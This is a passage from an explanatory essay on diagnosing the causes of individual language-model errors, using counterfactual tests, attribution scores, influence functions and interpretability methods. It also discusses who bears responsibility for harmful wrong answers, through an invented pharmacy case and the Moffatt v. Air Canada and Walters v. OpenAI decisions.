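| Remove earlier turns, documents or instructions | Something in the removed text made a difference | The error does not depend on that text alone |
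| Add the missing fact | The model can use the fact when it is in the prompt | The model may be misreading the question or ignoring the text |
| Change the model | Something about the first model made a difference | The models may share a fault, or the question may be ambiguous |

An investigator first runs the original prompt repeatedly, because the later steps compare other results with its failure rate. If the original prompt fails in three of ten runs and a reworded one fails in one of ten, the difference could easily be chance. An 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 30% to 10% requires about 60 runs of each prompt.

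If adding the fact to the prompt produces a correct answer, that doesn't show whether the model had never stored the fact or had failed to recall it, because almost any model can name Oasis after reading that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk. Changing the model rarely isolates the cause either, because another model usually differs in training data, size, post-training and serving software all at once.

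Removing a document also shortens the prompt, so replacing it with an irrelevant one of the same length is a better test of whether its content mattered.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the search tool fetched a page that wrongly names the Stone Roses, and the model would have given the same wrong answer without it. Removing the page doesn't correct the answer, and neither does switching to a better model that trusts the page, but doing both does. The investigator therefore has to test combinations of changes, and five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations.

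### Scores for prompts and models

In *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (*Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen turned two of these steps, rewording the prompt and changing the model, into scores. They aimed to distinguish hallucinations caused by the prompt from those caused by the model.

Let H(P, M) be the share of responses with errors when model M receives prompts of type P. The prompt sensitivity score of a model over n types of prompt is

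PS = (1/n) Σ_i |H(P_i, M) − H̄(M)|

where H̄(M) is the model's average error rate. If a model's error rates with three types of prompt are 20%, 25% and 45%, the average is 30%, and the score is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.10. The model variability score keeps the prompt the same and compares m models:

MV = (1/m) Σ_j |H(P, M_j) − H̄(P)|

where H̄(P) is the average error rate of the models with that prompt.

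The experiment used five open models, five types of prompt and 100 examples from each of three datasets, at a temperature of 0.7. Anh-Hoang and colleagues separated high scores from low ones at the medians, 0.079 for PS and 0.057 for MV.

| Model | PS | MV | Published category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant |
| Mistral 7B | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed origin |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant |
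| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed origin |
| Gwen | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed origin |

Mistral is below both medians, so by the article's rules its errors should be "unclassified", the category for noise. Because the cutoffs are medians, each label also depends on which other models are in the study. The formula for MV gives one score for each prompt, but the table has one for each model, and Anh-Hoang and colleagues do not explain how they got the model scores from the prompt scores.

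The prompts are a bigger problem. Error rates averaged 38.3% with vague prompts and 18.1% with prompts for step-by-step reasoning. But the example vague prompt suggests that the Swiss capital is Geneva, while the step-by-step example states that it is Bern. If the other prompts resembled these, the comparison mostly measures the effect of giving a model false rather than correct information.

The article also reports error rates for GPT-4, although its section on limitations states that the study did not evaluate GPT-4.

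Even with better data, the scores would describe averages, not single errors. If every model repeated the same misconception equally often with every prompt, both scores would be zero. The errors would then count as noise even though they were persistent, perhaps because of false statements in the models' shared training data.

### From a failure rate to one failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful experiment finds a model fails in 5% of runs with an ordinary wording and in 20% with an odd one. If a user chose the odd wording and got a wrong answer, how likely is it that the wording caused the error?

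Out of 100 runs with the odd wording, 20 fail. If five of these would have failed with the ordinary wording too, the odd wording caused the other 15. The probability of causation is then

(0.20 − 0.05) / 0.20 = 0.75

This assumes that the odd wording never prevents a failure. Any random draws that would lead to a wrong answer with the ordinary wording must also lead to one with the odd wording. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. The table shows two ways 100 sets of random draws could produce the same failure rates.

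| Result | With monotonicity | No overlap in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong with both wordings | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong only with the odd wording | 15 | 20 |
| Wrong only with the ordinary wording | 0 | 5 |
| Right with both wordings | 80 | 75 |
| Chance that the odd wording caused a failure | 75% | 100% |

A single run cannot show which column is correct, because it uses only one wording. More runs would give better estimates of the two failure rates, 5% and 20%, but would not show how often the same draws would fail with both wordings. If the failures were independent, 1 in 100 sets of draws would fail with both, and the probability of causation would be 95%.

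So 75% is the lowest value these failure rates allow. With smaller effects, the range can be too wide to be useful. If the odd wording raised the failure rate only from 5% to 8%, the probability of causation could be anywhere from 37.5% to 100%, so it might or might not meet a legal standard of proof.

The rates must also apply to the question the user asked, not just to an average over many questions.

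### Replaying the same random draws

An investigator who could keep the random draws and change only the wording would not have to rely on failure rates. The Gumbel-max trick makes this possible by separating the random part of sampling from the part that depends on the prompt. For each token v, the computer draws a random number g_v, the noise, and adds it to the token's logit ℓ_v. It then picks the token with the highest total:

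y = argmax_v (ℓ_v + g_v)

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution. To generate a value, the computer draws a number u between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(−ln u). This procedure selects each token with exactly the probability that softmax gives it at a temperature of 1. For other temperatures, the computer first divides the logits by the temperature T.

Once the noise is fixed, the prompt and the weights determine the text. Suppose that each name is a single token, and that the odd wording gives "Oasis" a logit of 1.0 and "The Stone Roses" 1.2, while an ordinary wording gives them 2.0 and 1.0.

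| | Noise for Oasis / Stone Roses | Totals with the odd wording | Totals with the ordinary wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 1.1 / 1.7 (wrong) | 2.1 / 1.5 (right) |
| Run 2 | −0.3 / 1.6 | 0.7 / 2.8 (wrong) | 1.7 / 2.6 (wrong) |

The user sees the same wrong answer in both runs, but the wording made a difference only in the first.

Services don't normally store this noise, so the investigator has to work backwards from the text. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, do this to produce improved versions of student essays that stay close to the originals. Their method has four steps:

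1. Run the model on the original prompt and text to get the logits at each position.
2. For the token that actually appears there, draw noise high enough for it to win.
3. For every other token, draw noise low enough for it to lose.
4. Change the prompt and choose new tokens with the recovered noise.

They can also multiply the noise by a factor β. Higher values keep the new text closer to the original, but only β = 1 replays the original randomness. Their way of drawing the winning noise leaves out some values that could have produced the same token. This is acceptable for rewriting essays but would bias an estimate of how often a wording causes an error.

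Many noise values fit the same text, so this again gives only a probability. In the invented example, the model is wrong 55% of the time with the odd wording and 27% of the time with the ordinary one. When the noise leads to a wrong answer with the odd wording, the same noise leads to the right answer with the ordinary wording in about 51% of cases.

The monotonicity formula gives this figure. With only two candidates, the Gumbel method always satisfies monotonicity, because noise that overcomes a large margin would also overcome a smaller one. Monotonicity is therefore built into the method, and the result does not test it.

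Other ways of sampling can produce the same failure rates but different counterfactuals. Suppose a coin toss decides every answer, and a model is wrong half the time with each of two wordings, A and B. In one version, heads gives a wrong answer with either wording, so changing the wording would not have corrected a wrong answer. In another, heads gives a wrong answer only with A and tails only with B, so any wrong answer would have been right with the other wording and the same toss. Testing each wording separately shows a 50% failure rate in both versions.

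Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is not unique. They defend Gumbel noise because it is simple and has a precedent, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone described human choices in a similar way in 1927. They also prove that noise added to the logits in this way must follow the Gumbel distribution to reproduce the softmax probabilities.

Long answers are also harder to compare in practice. If the new wording makes the model insert an extra word before the tenth token, the noise recovered for that token applies at a different point in the sentence. The comparison is clearest for the first token that differs.

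The method can also show how a change to the model itself alters a particular text. Ravfogel and colleagues used it on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B and found that edits intended to change how the models treat gender also altered unrelated text.

### Why shares of blame are not unique

When two factors contribute to an error, people may want to know how much each contributed. The table gives invented failure probabilities for questions about common and rare facts, each asked in two wordings.

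| | Ordinary wording | Odd wording |
|---|---|---|
| Common fact | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Rare fact | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Rarity alone adds 0.10 to the probability of failure, and the odd wording alone adds 0.05. Together they add 0.50, which is 0.35 more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra 0.35 is an interaction, which appears only when both factors are present. Such an interaction is plausible because the model often favors the correct answer by only a small margin when the fact is rare.

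The Shapley method averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be introduced. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members.

| Order | Added by the rare fact | Added by the odd wording |
|---|---|---|
| Rare fact first | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Odd wording first | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.225 |

The two averages add up to the full 0.50. The method gives each factor its separate effect plus 0.175, which is half of the interaction. But the failure rates don't require an equal split. Dividing the 0.50 in proportion to the separate effects would give 0.33 to the rare fact and 0.17 to the wording.

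The shares also depend on which factors we count. Suppose the 0.35 interaction arises only when the model has no search tool, and the tool makes no other difference. If we count the missing tool as a third factor, the Shapley method splits the interaction equally among the three. The rare fact now gets 0.217, the wording 0.167 and the missing tool 0.117, although the failure rates in the table have not changed.

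These shares are parts of an increase in the probability of error, so they can't be applied to a single error. If a wrong answer required both the rare fact and the odd wording, changing either would have prevented it. Each is then fully a cause of the error, and it makes no sense to say that the rare fact caused 55% of it.

Anh-Hoang and colleagues also propose a score for interactions, the Joint Attribution Score. For each combination of prompt and model, they multiply the error rate's difference from the model's average by its difference from the prompt's average. They then average these products and divide by the standard deviations for prompts and models. They take a positive score to mean that certain combinations amplify errors. But the average product is algebraically equal to the average squared interaction, which is never negative. The score therefore measures how large the interactions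 are, but not whether they increase or reduce errors.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

The diagnostic sequence can suggest that a fact is missing or wrong in the model, but not which documents are responsible. Influence functions estimate how the model's output would change if a training document had counted slightly more. For a document z and an answer y to a prompt x, the influence is approximately

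influence = ∇log p(y | x) · H⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

The two gradients measure how each weight affects the probabilities of the answer and the document. The matrix H describes how sharply the training penalty curves as the weights change, so H⁻¹ accounts for how far training could move each weight. A positive result means more emphasis on the document would make the answer more likely.

Suppose a model has two weights and H⁻¹ has no effect. If the gradient for "The Stone Roses" is (1, 2), a document with the gradient (3, 1) has an influence of 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. A document with the gradient (2, −1) has an influence of 0, although it also changes the weights.

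In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that documents mentioning the key phrases in the opposite order had almost no influence. This fits models' difficulty with reversed questions.

The estimate applies to a small change near the final weights, so it does not prove that removing the document and retraining the model would have produced the right answer. A new training run could differ for other reasons. If 500 pages contain the same false claim, removing one may have no visible effect, even though the 500 together could be the cause.

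OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for long passages that appear word for word in a response, and displays the documents that contain them. If it finds a page with the false claim that the Stone Roses played their first gig at the Boardwalk, the investigator knows that the claim was in the training data.

A match does not prove that the page affected the answer. The model might have produced the same words without it, and a common phrase such as "played their first gig at" could match many irrelevant pages. Finding no match doesn't rule out the data as a cause either, because a page could make the same false claim in different words.

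### Looking inside the network

Attribution graphs trace the steps between the prompt and the answer. In Anthropic's 2025 method, researchers train another network, called a transcoder, to imitate part of the model. The transcoder represents that part's calculation with many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular city. The graph links the prompt's tokens to the active features, and those features to the logits, and gives the strength of each link as a number.

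In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic used such graphs to examine why Claude 3.5 Haiku invents some answers. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default. When the model recognises a name, "known entity" features suppress them, which lets it answer questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan. It declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name.

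The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. Similarly, a model could recognise the Boardwalk as a Manchester club and try to answer even if it could not recall which band played its first gig there.

The graph by itself is a hypothesis, because the transcoder only approximates the model, so Anthropic also changed the features directly. Activating the "known answer" features led the model to claim that Michael Batkin plays chess. This is good evidence of a cause under the difference-making definition, because changing one part of the process changed the answer. But Anthropic reported getting satisfying insight from its graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so an investigator can't count on finding an explanation for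 any given error.

In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues used attribution graphs to study rude wording. They first added one word to the end of each of 900 questions and tested seven models at temperature zero, requiring single-token answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

| Added word | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 2 2B |
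|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 59.1 | 24.4 |
| Polite ("please") | 63.3 | 59.9 | 19.9 |
| Random ("banana") | 60.3 | 45.9 | 15.7 |
| Mildly rude ("silly") | 62.9 | 59.6 | 15.9 |
| Very offensive | 62.0 | 46.9 | 15.6 |

In four of the seven models, accuracy fell as the words at the end of the question became ruder. But random words did more harm than very offensive ones in six of the seven. Much of the effect may therefore come from having an irrelevant word there. Without the random words as a comparison, rudeness would have looked like the main cause. The effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant when the models could answer freely.

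Shimgekar and colleagues compared the attribution graphs of different versions of a question in three small models. They labelled the quarter of features whose activity varied least between versions "core" and the quarter whose activity varied most "variant". On a set of elementary science questions, very offensive words raised the activity of variant features by 163% and their influence on the answer by 70%, compared with the unaltered question, and lowered the activity of core features by 39%.

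Variant features are selected for reacting to the added word, so part of this result follows from the definitions. The most active features often just represented that word, such as "banana" or an insult. The increase in influence is more informative because it was not used to select the features, but the standardised effect was very small (a Cohen's d of 0.07, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small).

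Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the added words divert computation from stable reasoning to less reliable features. The graphs are compatible with this, but a feature's stability does not show that it performs reasoning. Shimgekar and colleagues also did not switch off the variant features to see whether the right answers returned, and they warn against treating the graphs as definitive causal explanations.

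### Changing one component

Most current language models are transformers, and transformers can decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declined to answer about Michael Batkin, is a transformer, and "I don't know" can be a fluent continuation of a text. Both points count against the argument in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) that the design of transformers makes invented answers unavoidable, because they must always produce a fluent continuation and have no way to abstain.

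Testing whether attention causes errors requires a similar model without it. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compares Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models, which instead carry a running summary of the text from one position to the next. It uses five pairs matched by size, from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families learned from the same data with the same tokenizer.

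In the first test, each model in the largest pair answered only three of 200 difficult factual questions correctly. Replacing attention therefore did not help with missing facts, but the test could hardly have revealed a difference with scores this low.

The models then read short texts containing a false statement, for example that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The texts covered 111 facts, with the false statement in different places, which gave 666 tests per model.

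| Approximate size of the pair | Pythia repeated the falsehood | Mamba repeated the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 646 | 427 |
| 0.8 to 1 billion | 653 | 542 |
| 1.4 billion | 648 | 186 |
| 2.8 billion | 650 | 566 |

Sadi and colleagues left the smallest pair of models out of their interpretation because those models often failed to find the relevant statement. In the other four pairs, the difference remained when they looked only at facts both models knew. The larger Mamba models could usually read a true statement from the text when they did not already know the fact, but this check covered only eight facts for the largest of them.

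How often the same false statement led to an error therefore depended on the type of network. The two families also differ in other parts of their design and in their training settings, so this does not prove that attention alone is responsible. Mamba's results varied with size, from 186 repetitions at 1.4 billion parameters to 566 at 2.8 billion.

It is also debatable whether repeating the falsehood is an error here. The worked examples in the prompt included an instruction to answer only from the text, so a model that answered "Sydney" was following it. The experiment shows which models rely more on the prompt, which helps or hurts depending on whether the document is correct.

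In a second experiment, Sadi and colleagues tested whether an early mistake causes later ones. They took 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it, replaced the wrong fact with the correct one, and let the model continue from there. The share of answers with further errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

Two controls count against the explanation that the models had learned the correct fact but kept to a mistake they had already made. Replacing the original error with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, and when asked for the fact separately, the models gave the right answer in only two of the 111 cases.

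How the researchers selected answers may also explain part of the drop. They chose answers that already contained further claims based on an error, so almost any new continuation would probably look better. Their rule for attributing an error to an early commitment requires both a successful repair and a correct separate answer, and only one of the 111 errors met it.

### Who can run these tests

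The people who receive a wrong answer usually have the least access to its possible causes.

| Method | What it requires | Who can normally use it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rewording the question | Sending prompts | Anyone |
| Removing context | Control of the full prompt | Deployers; users only for text they added |
| Replacing a fact within an answer | A service that continues a partial answer | Users of services that offer this; anyone running an open-weight model |
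| Replaying random draws | All logits and control of token selection | Developers; anyone running an open-weight model |
| Attribution graphs | Weights and a trained transcoder | Developers; researchers working with some open-weight models |
| Influence functions | Weights, training data and much computing power | Developers; researchers working with models whose data are public |
| OLMoTrace | A searchable copy of the training data | Anyone, but only for supported OLMo models |
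| Comparing network designs | Matched models trained on the same data | Anyone for Pythia and Mamba; otherwise mostly developers |

Many developers publish a model's weights without the documents it learned from, and the weights alone are not enough to trace an answer to those documents. Outsiders can measure how often a closed commercial model answers wrongly under different prompts, but they need the developer's help to examine its weights or training data.

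To repeat the original run, an investigator also needs the full prompt (including the system instructions and any retrieved documents), the exact model version, the temperature and other settings, and ideally the random seed. The deployer has to save the prompt and settings when the model answers, before anyone knows the answer is wrong. A user who kept only the question and the reply may be unable to reproduce the error even at temperature zero, because other parts of the prompt may have changed.

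## Who is responsible when many parties contributed

In an invented case set in 2027, an Irish pharmacy chain offers customers a chat assistant under its own name, running on a model from a large developer. A customer who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks, "Is it OK to have Nurofen while I'm on warfarin?" Nurofen is a brand of ibuprofen, which can cause dangerous bleeding in people on warfarin. The assistant answers that the two are safe together at normal doses. The customer takes the normal dose for a week and is hospitalised with internal bleeding.

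The pharmacy repeats the question at temperature zero and gets the same wrong answer every time. The assistant warns against the combination when the pharmacy writes "ibuprofen" instead of "Nurofen", and in every other wording the pharmacy tries. The failure also disappears when the pharmacy removes the 40-word limit on answers from its instructions. The brand name and the length limit both caused the error, because changing either one would have prevented it.

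### Cause, blame, explanation and compensation

The customer's choice of words helped cause the wrong answer, but few people would blame someone for using the brand name on the box. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. Typing a brand name is not a faulty action, but limiting the length of medical answers without testing the effect might be.

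People can owe an explanation without being to blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies Nissenbaum's work to machine learning and combines it with a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens. He describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify what happened, and a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and sometimes impose sanctions. The forum could be a court, a regulator, a journalist or the injured person. The pharmacy may have to answer a regulator's questions before anyone knows whether it did anything wrong, and its director may have to answer them even though an employee wrote the length limit.

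Compensation does not always depend on blame. Many legal systems make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they took reasonable care. One reason is that a company can spread the cost over all its customers, while an injured person would have to bear it alone.

### Many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson argued that blaming whoever was formally in charge, or the organisation as a whole, distorts the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

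Nissenbaum found the same problem at four levels in software. Often nobody in a company is responsible for every decision about a program. Different groups of engineers write its parts, sometimes with code from outside. The program depends on other programs, and all of them run on hardware that may be faulty. Anthropic's 2025 faults spanned several of these levels.

Machine learning involves even more people. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues describe a process in which one group defines the task and selects the data, and others choose the type of model. Developers then train many versions and keep the one with the best score, and someone else monitors it in use. Many companies also build on another company's general-purpose model, so their product is affected by decisions made when that model was developed. If the model's creator did not make clear what it was suitable for, the creator may share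 the blame.

They consider tracing such harms a technical challenge that people can address. This is optimistic for a single answer from a language model, because influence functions and attribution graphs leave much unexplained and most people can't use them. But Thompson's approach doesn't require a complete explanation. The pharmacy's tests show that the length limit contributed, even though they don't reveal why the network treats "Nurofen" and "ibuprofen" differently. The pharmacy can also find out whether anyone tested the limit before adding it.

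It can also be unclear who deserves an explanation. Every customer who asked about warfarin and Nurofen by name was at risk, although only one went to hospital.

### Errors that everyone expects

Software companies have long described bugs as inevitable. Nissenbaum saw this as a barrier to accountability, because people tend not to hold anyone responsible for something nobody could help. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues think the excuse is more plausible for machine learning, where some errors follow from the statistical method. They imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers can dismiss any particular mistake as one of the expected 6%. If accuracy falls well below 94%, the developers may still call the problem a bug instead of admitting they were careless.

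In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the manufacturers and operators of machines that learn can't, in principle, predict what the machines will do, so they can't fairly be held responsible for it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard replied that people have more ways of holding each other responsible than this argument allows.

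A company can often estimate how many dangerous answers its assistant will give, although Matthias is right that nobody could have predicted the answer to this customer's question. If the pharmacy's assistant answers 100,000 questions about drug combinations a year, and one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, the pharmacy should expect about ten dangerous answers a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of a year with none is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The company can't know which customers will receive these answers, but it can decide in advance whether to launch the service, what checks to add and how to pay for injuries.

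A predictable error rate does not prove that anyone was at fault, since careful doctors and reference books also make mistakes. It matters whether someone could have lowered the rate at a reasonable cost. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose. A party is careless if it omits a precaution with

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If a precaution prevents only part of the harm, its cost has to be compared with that part.

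Suppose one in 20 dangerous answers leads to an injury that costs €50,000. Ten dangerous answers a year then cause an expected loss of €25,000. A program that replaces brand names with the names of their ingredients before the question reaches the model might prevent 80% of this loss, or €20,000. By Hand's test, leaving the program out would be careless if it costs €5,000 a year, but not if it costs €200,000. The formula is crude because it expresses injuries in money and ignores that the pharmacy saves the cost while the customer suffers the injury.

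Which errors count as unavoidable also changes as tools improve. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues note that a new debugging tool can turn an excusable bug into a sign of negligence. Metamorphic testing could have this effect for language models. A tester can replace each ingredient with its brand names and flag any question for which the advice changes. A pharmacy that had skipped such an easy test could hardly call this error unavoidable.

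*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, concludes that organisations have to manage wrong answers instead of waiting for developers to eliminate them. It cites the bound by Kalai and colleagues, but that bound does not cover post-training and so does not show that any particular wrong answer was unavoidable.

A careful tester would still miss some failures, such as those triggered by wording that only one customer in a million uses. Perhaps nobody is to blame for these, as Matthias feared. The pharmacy can still owe the customer an explanation, and the law can still require it to pay.

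### Blaming the computer or the nearest person

Another of Nissenbaum's barriers is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Once people have blamed the computer, they tend to look less closely at the people behind it. She compares this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which played a causal role but had no intentions. The pharmacy would make the same mistake if it told the customer only that "the AI got it wrong."

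Under California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the system and its makers.

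The pharmacy could create such a position by having a pharmacist approve every answer. A pharmacist who has to approve 600 answers in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, including breaks. The pharmacist would then have signed off on any wrong answer without having had time to check it properly. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that proposals for human oversight often don't specify who reviews the answers, what evidence they see and whether they have the authority to overrule the system.

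### What each party controls and knows

| Party | What it controls | What it usually knows | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The accuracy of the text it publishes or sells | Where the text comes from | How the text affects a model's answers |
| Developer | Training data, weights and updates | Results of tests on many tasks | Many details of each deployer's service and customers |
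| Deployer | Instructions, search tools, warnings and checks | What the service is for and who uses it | The training data and often the weights |
| User | The question and what to do with the answer | Their own circumstances | Hidden instructions and the answers to other wordings |

Someone who wrote a web page about Nurofen years ago probably had no idea that a developer would train a model on it, so blaming that person for the model's answer would make little sense, even if the page contributed to it. A company that sells a database of drug interactions and promises it is accurate has a clearer duty, because it knows what its customers will use the data for.

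Only the developer can change the weights of a closed model, and it can measure error rates on a larger scale than most deployers can. But it can't test every use of a general-purpose model, so it can reasonably leave some tests to deployers if it tells them about known weaknesses, such as less reliable answers when a question uses brand names.

The pharmacy knows that people will ask about medicines and which brands it sells, so it is in the best position to test the model on those names. It also added the length limit. Even a model's developer can misjudge the effect of such a limit. In 2026, a length limit in Anthropic's own product reduced performance on one evaluation.

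A deployer can also act without changing the model. *A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) divides measures against harmful output into four phases: selecting the training data, adjusting the model afterwards, designing the prompt, and checking the finished text. The last phase requires only access to the output, so the pharmacy could block or regenerate a dangerous answer from a closed model. This takes extra time and computing power, and customers may have to wait for the complete answer before seeing any of it.

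### Whether users should write better prompts

Wang and colleagues write that, according to many studies, prompt quality largely determines how well a model reasons. In their example, "Write about the company's goals" produces generic text, while a prompt that asks for two paragraphs of a business proposal about expanding into renewable energy in 2024 produces more useful text.

This is good advice when the prompt lacks information that only the user has, such as the city in the question about the Boardwalk. A pharmacy customer should likewise mention other medicines and any history of ulcers.

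The question about Nurofen wasn't missing any such information. Replacing the brand name with "ibuprofen" would have helped only because the model handled one word better than the other, and the customer couldn't have known that. Even experts can't predict such differences reliably, because the best wording varies from question to question. General advice about prompts may improve a user's average results without protecting them from a particular error.

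As a useful precaution, users can ask the same question in two ways and compare the answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of wordings always produce a wrong answer and that a user picks two wordings independently. The answers will disagree 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), and both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time. But the user still has to find out which answer is right when the two disagree, and an error that persists across wordings will appear in both.

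We can fairly expect more checking from some users than from others. A lawyer can look up a case before citing it in court, and a journalist can call the person named in a story. Someone who asks a pharmacy about two common medicines is already consulting the place where they would normally check. The customer would bear more of the responsibility if they had ignored the assistant's advice to speak to a pharmacist before combining any medicine with warfarin.

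### Two decisions about false answers

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, considered how far customers should check what a company's chatbot tells them. After their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said they could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and later asked for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused.

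Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that they had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

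Rivers also noted that Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision does not establish that a language model wrote the answer. Rivers could decide the case without knowing whether one had, or whether Moffatt would have received the right answer to a differently worded question. Air Canada had not shown what the reduced fare would have been, so he assumed that any evidence it had would not have helped its case and accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 per flight. A tribunal could reason similarly about a company that withholds its chat logs, although Rivers applied this reasoning only to the fare.

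A Georgia court reached the opposite result in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. The case began in 2023, when Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) quotes Judge Tracie Cason's account of the conversation. Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and ChatGPT replied that it couldn't read documents from the internet.

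Riehl tried the link twice more. ChatGPT then falsely summarized the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl confirmed within about an hour and a half that this was untrue and never published it.

The right and wrong answers in this conversation are not a clean example of prompt sensitivity, because the prompt for the accurate summary contained the text of the complaint, while the later requests offered only a link that ChatGPT couldn't open. The change from a refusal to a false answer is more relevant, because Riehl kept asking for the same thing. But the earlier turns had become part of the prompt, and random sampling may also have contributed, so the cause is unclear from the conversation alone, and Cason did not need to identify it.

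*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent reasons why Walters lost. First, Judge Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could make mistakes, that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit began. Riehl also admitted that he had not believed the output, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

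Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the decision at length. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not challenge an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to avoid errors "industry-leading". As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", but he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false. He conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

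Cason rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply for releasing a model it knew would make mistakes. She wrote that this rule would amount to strict liability, making developers liable for every error their language models made, however careful they had been. Her reasoning fits the distinction between a predictable error rate and a failure to take reasonable precautions.

Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* describes an outside brief that suggested asking whether Walters could name a design decision that would have prevented the statements about him. This test is hard to meet for an outsider who can't examine the model. It would be easier in the pharmacy case, because the customer could point to the program that replaces brand names.

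Goldman thinks the ruling offers limited guidance because the case was so weak. He adds that a company as large as OpenAI practically sets the industry standard that a court will judge it by. Tedone expects warnings to carry less weight as people come to trust these systems and use them in their work. The law firm Benesch lists a later lawsuit, *Starbuck v. Google*, filed in Delaware in October 2025, over false accusations of sexual assault and criminal records.

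Prompt sensitivity may matter more in such cases than it did in *Walters*. In England, a person who sues for defamation has to show serious harm to their reputation. Tedone points out that users who enter similar prompts can get considerably different outputs, which makes it hard to determine how many people saw a false statement. If a statement appears under only one unusual wording, the claimant may be unable to show that anyone else saw it.

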